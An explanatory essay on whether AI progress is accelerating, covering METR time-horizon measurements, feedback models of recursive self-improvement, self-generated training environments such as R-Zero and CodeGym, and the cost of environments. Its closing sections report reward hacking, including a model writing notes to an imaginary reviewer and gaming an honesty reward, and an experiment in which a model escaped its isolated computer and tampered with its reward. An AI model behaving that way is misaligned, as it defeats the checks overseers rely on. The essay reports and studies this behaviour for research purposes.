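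The faster pace could be a lasting increase in the rate of progress due to reinforcement learning, or a large one-off gain that is still arriving. Laboratories have greatly increased the computing power they use for this kind of training, and if Ord is right that they can't keep increasing it, the pace may fall back.

### How far can we trust the time horizon?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had been using. METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The estimates had already become sensitive to the method of analysis, and correcting a modelling mistake in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

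In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

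The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

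Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range, the horizon would have risen unusually fast even if their underlying ability improved steadily.

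Ramez Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, doubts that the trend applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would suggest.

### When progress speeds up progress

In the examples so far, the developer adds environments from outside. Growth can also feed itself, if better models help people or other models make the next ones. A simple equation describes this:

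dI/dt = c × I^r

In the equation dI/dt = cI^r, I is the level of machine intelligence on some scale, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly the level affects the speed. If r is 0, a smarter system improves no faster than a less capable one. If r is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed.

The table shows the level over time if it starts at 1 and c is 0.1.

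| Time | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 2.50 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 2.90 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

The level grows exponentially only when r is exactly 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. With r = 0.5, that is about 1.41 times as long, so growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes only about 0.71 times as long. The first takes 5.9 units of time, the next 4.1 and the next 2.9. Like the earlier series that added up to 25, these shrinking times have a finite sum, in this case 20, so under this equation the level would double infinitely many times within 20 units of time.

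No physical system can do that, so some limit must take effect before time 20. The equation doesn't specify the limit or the level at which growth reaches it. The value of r is also hard to estimate from early data. At time 5, the four levels range only from 1.50 to 1.78, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide.

### What does r stand for?

The value of r depends on how we measure I, and intelligence has no natural unit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore apply the same reasoning to algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs half as much computing to train an equally good model, efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

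In their basic model, r is the sum of two effects:

r = (existing algorithms → new discoveries) + (AI capability → new discoveries) × (better algorithms → AI capability)

Each arrow stands for an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose 10% better algorithms speed up further discoveries by only 2%, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. Suppose they also make AI 10% more capable, which speeds up discoveries by another 5%. Then r = 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and growth gradually slows. If the more capable AI sped up discoveries by 10% instead of 5%, r would rise to 1.2 and growth would accelerate, even though new ideas would be as hard to find as before.

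r is very unlikely to be exactly 1. Technologies can still grow exponentially for decades with r below 1, as long as the effort behind them also grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, a one-time doubling of the number of researchers raises the level of technology but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing.

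World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. This growth in computing and staff could explain steady exponential progress in AI, so such progress is not evidence that r has reached 1.

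In this model, training environments are a form of data. If people build them, each batch raises the level of AI, and growth continues only while people keep adding more. Environments can raise r only if better models speed up the supply of good environments. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think that better filtering of pretraining data "seems to be a one-time boost", whereas AI might automate the supply of data for later training and help design environments.

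### Why might r stay below 1?

Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within months or a few years of starting to improve itself. One of his reasons, as Harris explains, is that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. AI depends on many components, such as search, computing and storage, and progress will be slow if any essential one is hard to speed up.

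Thorstad also criticises two well-known arguments for runaway growth. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which means r is always at least 1. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than most people and helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that such an example could show only that the claim holds at one level of intelligence, not at every level. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, argued that roughly constant effort had doubled hardware capacity every 18 months, so growing effort by ever smarter machines would double it faster and faster, but the effort behind hardware was never constant.

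Harder ideas alone aren't enough to keep r below 1 once a technology contributes to its own research. Chips improved about 3 million-fold from 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years, and this took only about 18 times as much research effort. Human researchers don't multiply when chips improve. If they had multiplied in proportion, research effort would have grown 3 million-fold, far more than was needed to offset the harder ideas, although factories and experiments would have slowed such researchers down in practice.

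Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is also compatible with a temporary acceleration, because AI could improve enormously while r was above 1, even if r later fell.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

Tom Davidson and several co-authors have developed the case that AI progress could accelerate through better software alone. Once AI systems can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so research effort grows without more people or chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated from past software progress that growth would not accelerate without this additional feedback loop. The case therefore depends on how strong the loop becomes.

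A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues adds feedback loops that run through the economy. More capable AI brings in money, which pays for chips and data, which make AI more capable. The effects of the loops add up, so no single loop has to exceed the threshold of 1 by itself. If software feedback contributed 0.6 and the economic loops 0.5, the total would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

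### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for software feedback. They multiply three quantities, and growth accelerates if the product is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points from better algorithms)

The estimated return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both appear to have tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The historical link between computing and the ECI suggests that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time computing grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For growth to be exponential, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

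The actual figure appears to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably too optimistic. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for growth to accelerate by itself, but is getting stronger.

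This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. In their formula, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so the estimated gain of 9% would exceed it. But if Claude only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, well below either threshold. Two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" in a short note about the work (METR, 2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

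METR has since examined one laboratory, Anthropic, from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

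The result depends on which models we count. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, which would be a level effect. The faster growth becomes clear only when we include the company's unreleased models.

Even a lasting doubling of pace wouldn't prove that r is above 1. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, but it was still growing, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. We would need to see the pace double again, without a matching increase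 in outside inputs, before concluding that it does.

### Exponential growth with a ceiling

Growth can be exponential for years and still be bounded. Add a ceiling K to the feedback equation with r = 1:

dI/dt = c × I × (1 − I/K)

Suppose I starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, and the ceiling K is 1,000. After five years, I has reached 31, compared with 32 if there were no ceiling. After ten years it is 506 instead of 1,024, and after fifteen it is 970 instead of 32,768. The 3% difference at five years is far too small to detect with a measure as uncertain as METR's horizon.

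METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown in the time horizon, and without one it can't reliably estimate a ceiling. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with most of their chess models. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released in the six years up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. That is good evidence of exponential growth over that period, but it can't show how high a ceiling might be.

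r can also fall over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work while another holds it back. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. When that process becomes ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, and further gains can't bring it below 1. Some parts are also close to their limits. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

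A much higher ceiling prolongs exponential growth only modestly, since making it a thousand times higher allows about ten more doublings. At one doubling every four months, those ten doublings would take three years and four months and would raise a task horizon of 16 hours to about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

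## Can AI systems that build their own training environments keep improving?

In the feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues, training environments can accelerate progress only if better models also speed up the supply of good environments. This would require a loop in which a model writes an environment, some tasks and a grader, and software checks that they work. A model, often a copy of the first, trains on them and then writes the next set, which should be harder or teach something new. Models could keep improving without people building anything for them if each round helps at least as much as the one before, but their ability would approach a limit if the gains shrink fast enough.

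Programs can now carry out each of these steps, at least in some fields. Software runs the training, and language models write tasks, tools and graders. But Huang and colleagues found in their survey that most methods for adjusting tasks to an agent's ability either work only where a program can check the answer or need people to maintain quality. People also choose the starting model and write the rules for discarding bad tasks.

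### Self-play in Go

DeepMind described an early and very successful training loop in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game. The improved network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from.

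AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero network that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor to that version.

The rules stayed the same, but the opponent improved as fast as the player. The scoring was also reliable because the rules determine who has won, however well or badly the two sides play, but many later training loops lack such reliable scoring.

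### How can a few rules teach so much?

Nobody put any Go strategy into AlphaGo Zero, so it is natural to ask where its knowledge came from. Standard information theory makes this look paradoxical. Let K(x), as in Legg and Hutter's formula, be the length of the shortest program that produces x. For any computation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Running a short program on a short input therefore can't produce anything that needs a long description. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the learning program for AlphaZero, which also plays chess, is short too. By this measure, its network of tens of millions of parameters contains almost no information beyond the rules.

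*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) resolves the paradox by accounting for how much computing the learner can do. A short program could play chess perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player with limited time needs a longer description of the game that covers openings, tactics and the value of each piece in different positions. All of this knowledge follows from the rules, but someone has to compute it before a player can use it.

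To measure such knowledge, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can predict some data X within a time limit T. They choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The remaining bits are the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what looks random to that learner. A million coin flips have an entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives heads and tails equal chances. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

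Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models soon learned completely. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54 their predictions kept improving with more computing, and the data had high epiplexity.

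All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. A system that generates worlds can therefore spend its whole budget on worlds that are trivial or look like noise. Hughes and colleagues excluded random noise from their definition of open-endedness for a similar reason.

A stronger learner can also have less to learn from the same world. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity fell abruptly once models had enough computing power to work through the steps one at a time. The models had probably found the short rule itself and no longer needed the patterns it creates. Finzi and colleagues consider this drop unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data.

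High epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer either. Finzi and colleagues trained some models to predict the moves of a chess game from the final position, and others to predict the final position from the moves. The models that worked backwards extracted more structure. After further training, they were much better than the other models at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

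Go has a finite number of positions, so a best strategy exists, and a player that found it would gain nothing more from self-play. Nobody knows how close AlphaGo Zero came to that strategy. Its skill was also limited to Go. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi with the same method, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. A system that builds its own training environments must be able to create new kinds of task if it is to develop broader ability.

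### Models that write their own exercises

Language models can write such tasks, and a program can sometimes check them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve programming exercises. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output, the input or the program from the other information, as in Sancaktar and colleagues' exercises. Before accepting an exercise, the software checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same result when run twice.

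The model also earns a reward for writing useful exercises. If it solves an exercise in a share s of its attempts, the reward for having written it is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

An exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. The model therefore earns the most by writing exercises it can only just solve, and these get harder as it improves.

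The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which it hadn't practised. It beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points on the combined average. However, a Llama model gained only 3.2 points from the loop, compared with 4.5 from ordinary training on human-selected problems.

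Larger models gained more: 5.7 points overall with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Training ran continuously rather than in rounds. On exercises like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 updates, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off. Although Zhao and colleagues call this learning from zero data, the models had been pretrained on huge amounts of human code and mathematics. Some of the improvement may come from using that knowledge more reliably.

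Other projects also take their scores from a source that the model can't easily corrupt. In *SPIRAL*, a language model plays two-player games against itself, so the rules determine the score, as in Go. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model inserts bugs into real code repositories and then repairs them, with tests as the grader. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.4 points, and it stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written bug reports throughout the run. These results can't show how long the gains would have continued.

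### Ten rounds without an outside check

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a language model without an outside check on their answers. One copy, the questioner, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, answers them. The solver attempts each problem several times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct. The questioner receives the highest reward when about half of the attempts give that answer. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning.

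Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the same method for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth, so an experiment that stopped after three rounds would have missed the decline.

One cause was that more and more of the problems made no sense, because they left out necessary information or contradicted themselves. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 76.5% of the problems valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trains the solver only on problems where between 30% and 80% of the attempts agree, to avoid those that are too easy or too hard. This filter raised the share of invalid problems, and only about 28% of those that passed it in the fifth round were valid. This is probably because meaningless problems produce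 scattered answers, which make them look suitably difficult.

To test whether invalid problems harmed training, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the model on 1,273 problems each. Both sets included the same 766 valid problems. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The copy trained on the repaired problems scored 49.9, while the other scored 46.5, barely above the starting score. Invalid problems can therefore cancel most of the benefit of training, but the experiment doesn't account for the whole fall to 34.6.

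The questioner also repeated itself, with three types of problem making up almost 60% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the questioner could avoid most of the penalty by rephrasing a problem. The software sorted problems of the most common type into 22 separate groups.

Majority voting can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the solver makes nine independent attempts. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, so the vote improves on a single attempt. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Training on the majority answer then makes the wrong answer more common, so the next vote is more likely to be wrong.

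Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, adds two checks. Before the loop begins, the solver learns to recognise invalid problems from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. During the loop, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new problem with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any is essentially the same. If one type makes up a share p of the batch, a problem of that type has about a (1 − p)^8 chance of passing. That is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%, so generating common types soon brings little reward.

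| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score before training | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Best score in the first five rounds | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Score after ten rounds | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Valid problems written in round one | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid problems written in round ten | 49.0% | At least 94.5% |
| Valid problems with the right majority answer, round ten | 2.1% | 54.7% |

R-Quest prevented the collapse but didn't produce steady growth. It gained about 5.5 points in the first five rounds and only 0.3 in the next five. By the standards of the previous section, this looks like a one-off gain that the model kept.

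The validity check mattered more than the repetition check. Without the validity check, scores still collapsed in the later rounds. It also worked better when the solver kept learning to recognise invalid problems than when it relied on a fixed judge. By the tenth round, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid problems in a separate test, but its balanced accuracy of 73% implies it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones.

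The loop didn't need the stronger model after the labelling, but that model's early help may have been essential, and the solver kept practising on the labelled examples in every round. R-Quest is therefore good evidence that a small amount of reliable outside information can keep a loop stable, but weaker evidence that a model can keep one stable without outside help.

Other experiments also differ in how long the gains last. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained agents to answer questions that they had to research with a search engine. The agents peaked within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) had models create their own visual problems, and average accuracy was still rising after five rounds. The gains lasted longer than R-Zero's, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline.

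Some researchers supply outside information throughout training. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes R-Few, which shows the questioner a few examples labelled by people, and SPICE, which bases each question on a retrieved passage of text. These passages may give the model new facts to ask about.

### When is checking easier than solving?

A model can set problems that it can't solve if it has another way to know the answer. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. Finding them may be practically impossible, but checking an answer takes only one multiplication. Absolute Zero uses the same method when it runs a program on an input, then shows the model the program and its output and asks for the input. Inserting a bug into code is also usually easier than finding one.

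Many kinds of work offer no such shortcut. Huang and colleagues describe a mismatch between how hard it is to generate tasks and how hard it is to verify the results. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is easy, but writing many good new problems is hard. In creative writing and healthcare, challenging tasks are easy to propose, but judging the results may take expert knowledge or depend on taste.

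Developers often use a language model as the judge in such fields. According to the survey, these judges tend to favour long answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. The last bias is especially dangerous in a closed loop, where the writer, solver and judge may all be copies of one model. If the copies share an error, none of them will correct it, and training can strengthen it.

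Huang and colleagues suggest that a strong model could break a complex task into smaller parts that a weaker judge can check. This would help with a long calculation, for instance, but less with a novel, because each chapter can be good even if the plot makes no sense.

### Building whole environments

Absolute Zero and R-Zero generate new tasks but hardly change the agent's environment. Other systems, such as EnvScaler and RandomWorld, generate parts of the environment too. RandomWorld generates a wide variety of tools for agents to use.

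*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong et al., 2026) turns programming problems into environments. One problem is to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list. Instead of writing a program, the agent uses a tool that reveals one number at a time. If the hidden list is 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20, the agent might look at the third number, then the first and second, and submit 9. A language model writes the tools by breaking up a known solution to the original problem.

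Generated environments can crash, run out of memory or lack a tool the agent needs. To find such faults, the researchers have a language model write ten programs that try to solve each environment. They keep the environment if at least one program passes every test. The expected results come from the known solution, so this check doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. They also discard tasks that need fewer than ten tool calls and tasks that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solves more than a quarter of the time.

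This left about 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 tasks. After training on them, the same Qwen model scored 8.7 points higher on τ-bench, which was not part of its training.

CodeGym automates the building of environments, but a separate model wrote them in advance, and the trained agent didn't write a better set for its successor. The method also depends on existing problems with known solutions. It can turn them into new kinds of practice, but much harder environments would require much harder problems. The solvability check discards any environment that the model writing the solutions can't solve, including some that might have taught the agent the most.

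### Worlds made by video models

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, turns a written description into a moving picture that a person or agent can explore in real time. The model predicts each new frame from the earlier frames and the latest action, rather than writing the world's rules as a program. It could keep a world consistent for a few minutes, so an agent could turn away from a building and find it in the same place when it turned back.

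Google DeepMind also tested a nearly complete loop with SIMA 2, an agent that plays in 3D worlds. Genie 3 generated new worlds, while a Gemini model proposed tasks and estimated how well the agent did. The recorded attempts then helped train the next version. This removes much of the human work, but the rules and scores are now a model's estimates, whereas in Go both were exact, which helped make training reliable.

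An agent learns whatever its training environment rewards, even if the environment is inaccurate. If boxes in a simulated warehouse never fall when stacked badly, nothing trains the agent to stack them carefully. Random errors may largely average out over many attempts, but the agent builds consistent errors into what it learns. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes, for example, had learned a trick that worked only because of their simulator.

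Small errors also add up in long tasks. If each simulated step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step attempt is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. An early error can also affect everything that follows. A developer can find and correct a faulty rule in a program such as CodeGym, but a video model has no written rules, so the developer has to notice the fault in the pictures or compare the agent's behaviour with the real world.

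If the agent's experience then trains the model that generates the next world, the error can carry over into that world. R-Zero's answer keys deteriorated in a similar way. Occasional tests against reality could interrupt this process, but they would bring back some of the cost and delay that generated worlds avoid.

### Is the wider loop speeding up AI research?

Writing environments is only one part of AI research, and AI systems now help with much of the rest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic made the estimate itself, using its own models to rate the work, so any bias the models have toward their own output could have affected the result.

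In a system card published the same month, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. A system card is a company's account of a model's abilities and safety tests, so this finding is self-reported too.

The two findings are compatible, because Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling its speed. Suppose a project takes people 100 days of sequential work, and Claude does 26 of those days' work instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so it runs about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to eliminate half the days to double the speed. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

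On the central estimates in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, AI alone would have raised the pace of capability gains to about 1.7 times its earlier level, but the range of uncertainty includes a doubling.

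## Which limits are expected to bind?

AI systems that take over part of AI research can speed up progress only until another part holds it back. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to train on a million tasks but has only 200,000 good ones. Doubling the number of good tasks would double the useful training, while doubling the computing power would achieve little. Tasks remain the binding limit until the laboratory has a million good ones, after which computing power becomes the limit.

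Some limits cap the level a system can reach, however long we wait. A judge who can't tell good essays from excellent ones is a limit of this kind. Other limits, such as a drug trial that takes three years, only slow progress, and the system reaches the same level later.

### The supply of good environments

Someone has to build each environment, write its tasks and make sure the grader rewards the right thing. According to the people Barber and Denain interviewed, a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and an exceptionally complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. If the Slack copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A laboratory that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

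Supervising the work is a bigger difficulty than money. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher added that contractors may secretly have a language model write the tasks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as impossible tasks and graders that a model could cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

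Automatic methods also discard most of their raw material. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories and ended with 21,336 usable tasks (less than 5%). They believe demand is high enough for buyers to acquire failed start-ups just for their private code.

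The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that environments also lose value as models improve. If half of a laboratory's 100,000 useful tasks become too easy each year, it needs 50,000 new ones a year to keep the same number. The new tasks also have to be harder, which usually makes them more expensive to write and check. Models that build environments could ease the shortage, if those environments can be checked as fast as they are built.

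### How much can spending rise?

Estimates of what laboratories spend on environments differ widely. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The venture capital firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring the total to $450 million, less than half the figure in The Information's report.

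More recent figures show rapid growth but cover all kinds of training data. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026). About 91% came from AI model developers. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and the company expected to reach $2.8 billion by year-end. In November, investors valued it at $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

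Chinese laboratories buy from American suppliers too. Forbes estimated that the six largest spend about $500 million a year, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has given a separate figure for environments. We know that laboratories are paying billions for human expertise, but not how much of that money they spend on environments.

AI companies could afford to spend more on training environments. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion that year. A twentieth of that is $1.5 billion, and even $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000.

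However, he expects spending on environments to be only about a tenth of spending on computing for reinforcement learning. Companies have an industrial process for buying more chips, but they can't expand the skilled work of building environments nearly as fast.

He also doubts that better environments will speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. Companies have been improving their environments all along, so past progress already includes those gains. Further improvements may be necessary just to keep the same pace.

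Progress at Anthropic did speed up in the year after he wrote this. But METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, which would mean that environments people built without AI explain little of it. Anthropic may have used AI to help build environments, though, so environments could still have played an important role.

### When the grader is wrong

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. An agent asked to fix a bug might instead search the internet for the published solution, or look in the repository's history for a later version that contains the fix. Developers usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

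A small error in the grader matters most on hard tasks. Let p be the agent's true success rate and f the share of failed attempts that the grader wrongly passes. The share of rewarded attempts that don't deserve their reward is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 1% of its rewards are undeserved. That share rises to 33% if it succeeds 2% of the time, and to 91% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Training then makes the behaviour that earned the undeserved rewards more common, so the grader wrongly passes a larger share of failures. Developers who move on to harder tasks therefore need better graders than before, even if the agent becomes no better at cheating.

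In practice, agents become better at reward hacking. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. In February 2026, the company threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes in its code to an imaginary reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by piling up disclaimers.

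Faulty graders can also teach a model bad habits that appear outside the faulty environments. Anthropic tested this by training a large model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its isolated computer, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it overstates the harm a mostly sound collection would do. But it shows that a developer can't safely add doubtful environments and hope the good ones outweigh them.

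Some work has no reliable automatic check. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many pieces of code pass the same tests, though some are much better designed. According to ChinaTalk, data vendors hire consultants and designers to write lists of criteria for slide presentations, and the model developer then uses these lists in training. These lists cover only the qualities their writers thought of.

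Human experts can compare whole pieces of work instead. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test covering 44 occupations, experts choose between a model's work and a professional's without knowing in advance what a good answer must contain. This is much more flexible but far too slow for routine training. If each comparison takes half an hour, an expert needs 32 hours to judge 64 attempts at one task.

Weak judging can cap an AI's ability, as Silver and Sutton argued with their example of a cake recipe. Better judges would raise the cap, and so would breaking the work into parts that are easier to check.

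### What does it cost to practise?

Even a perfect task requires a lot of computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much a laboratory spends on practising one task:

tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts × reuses
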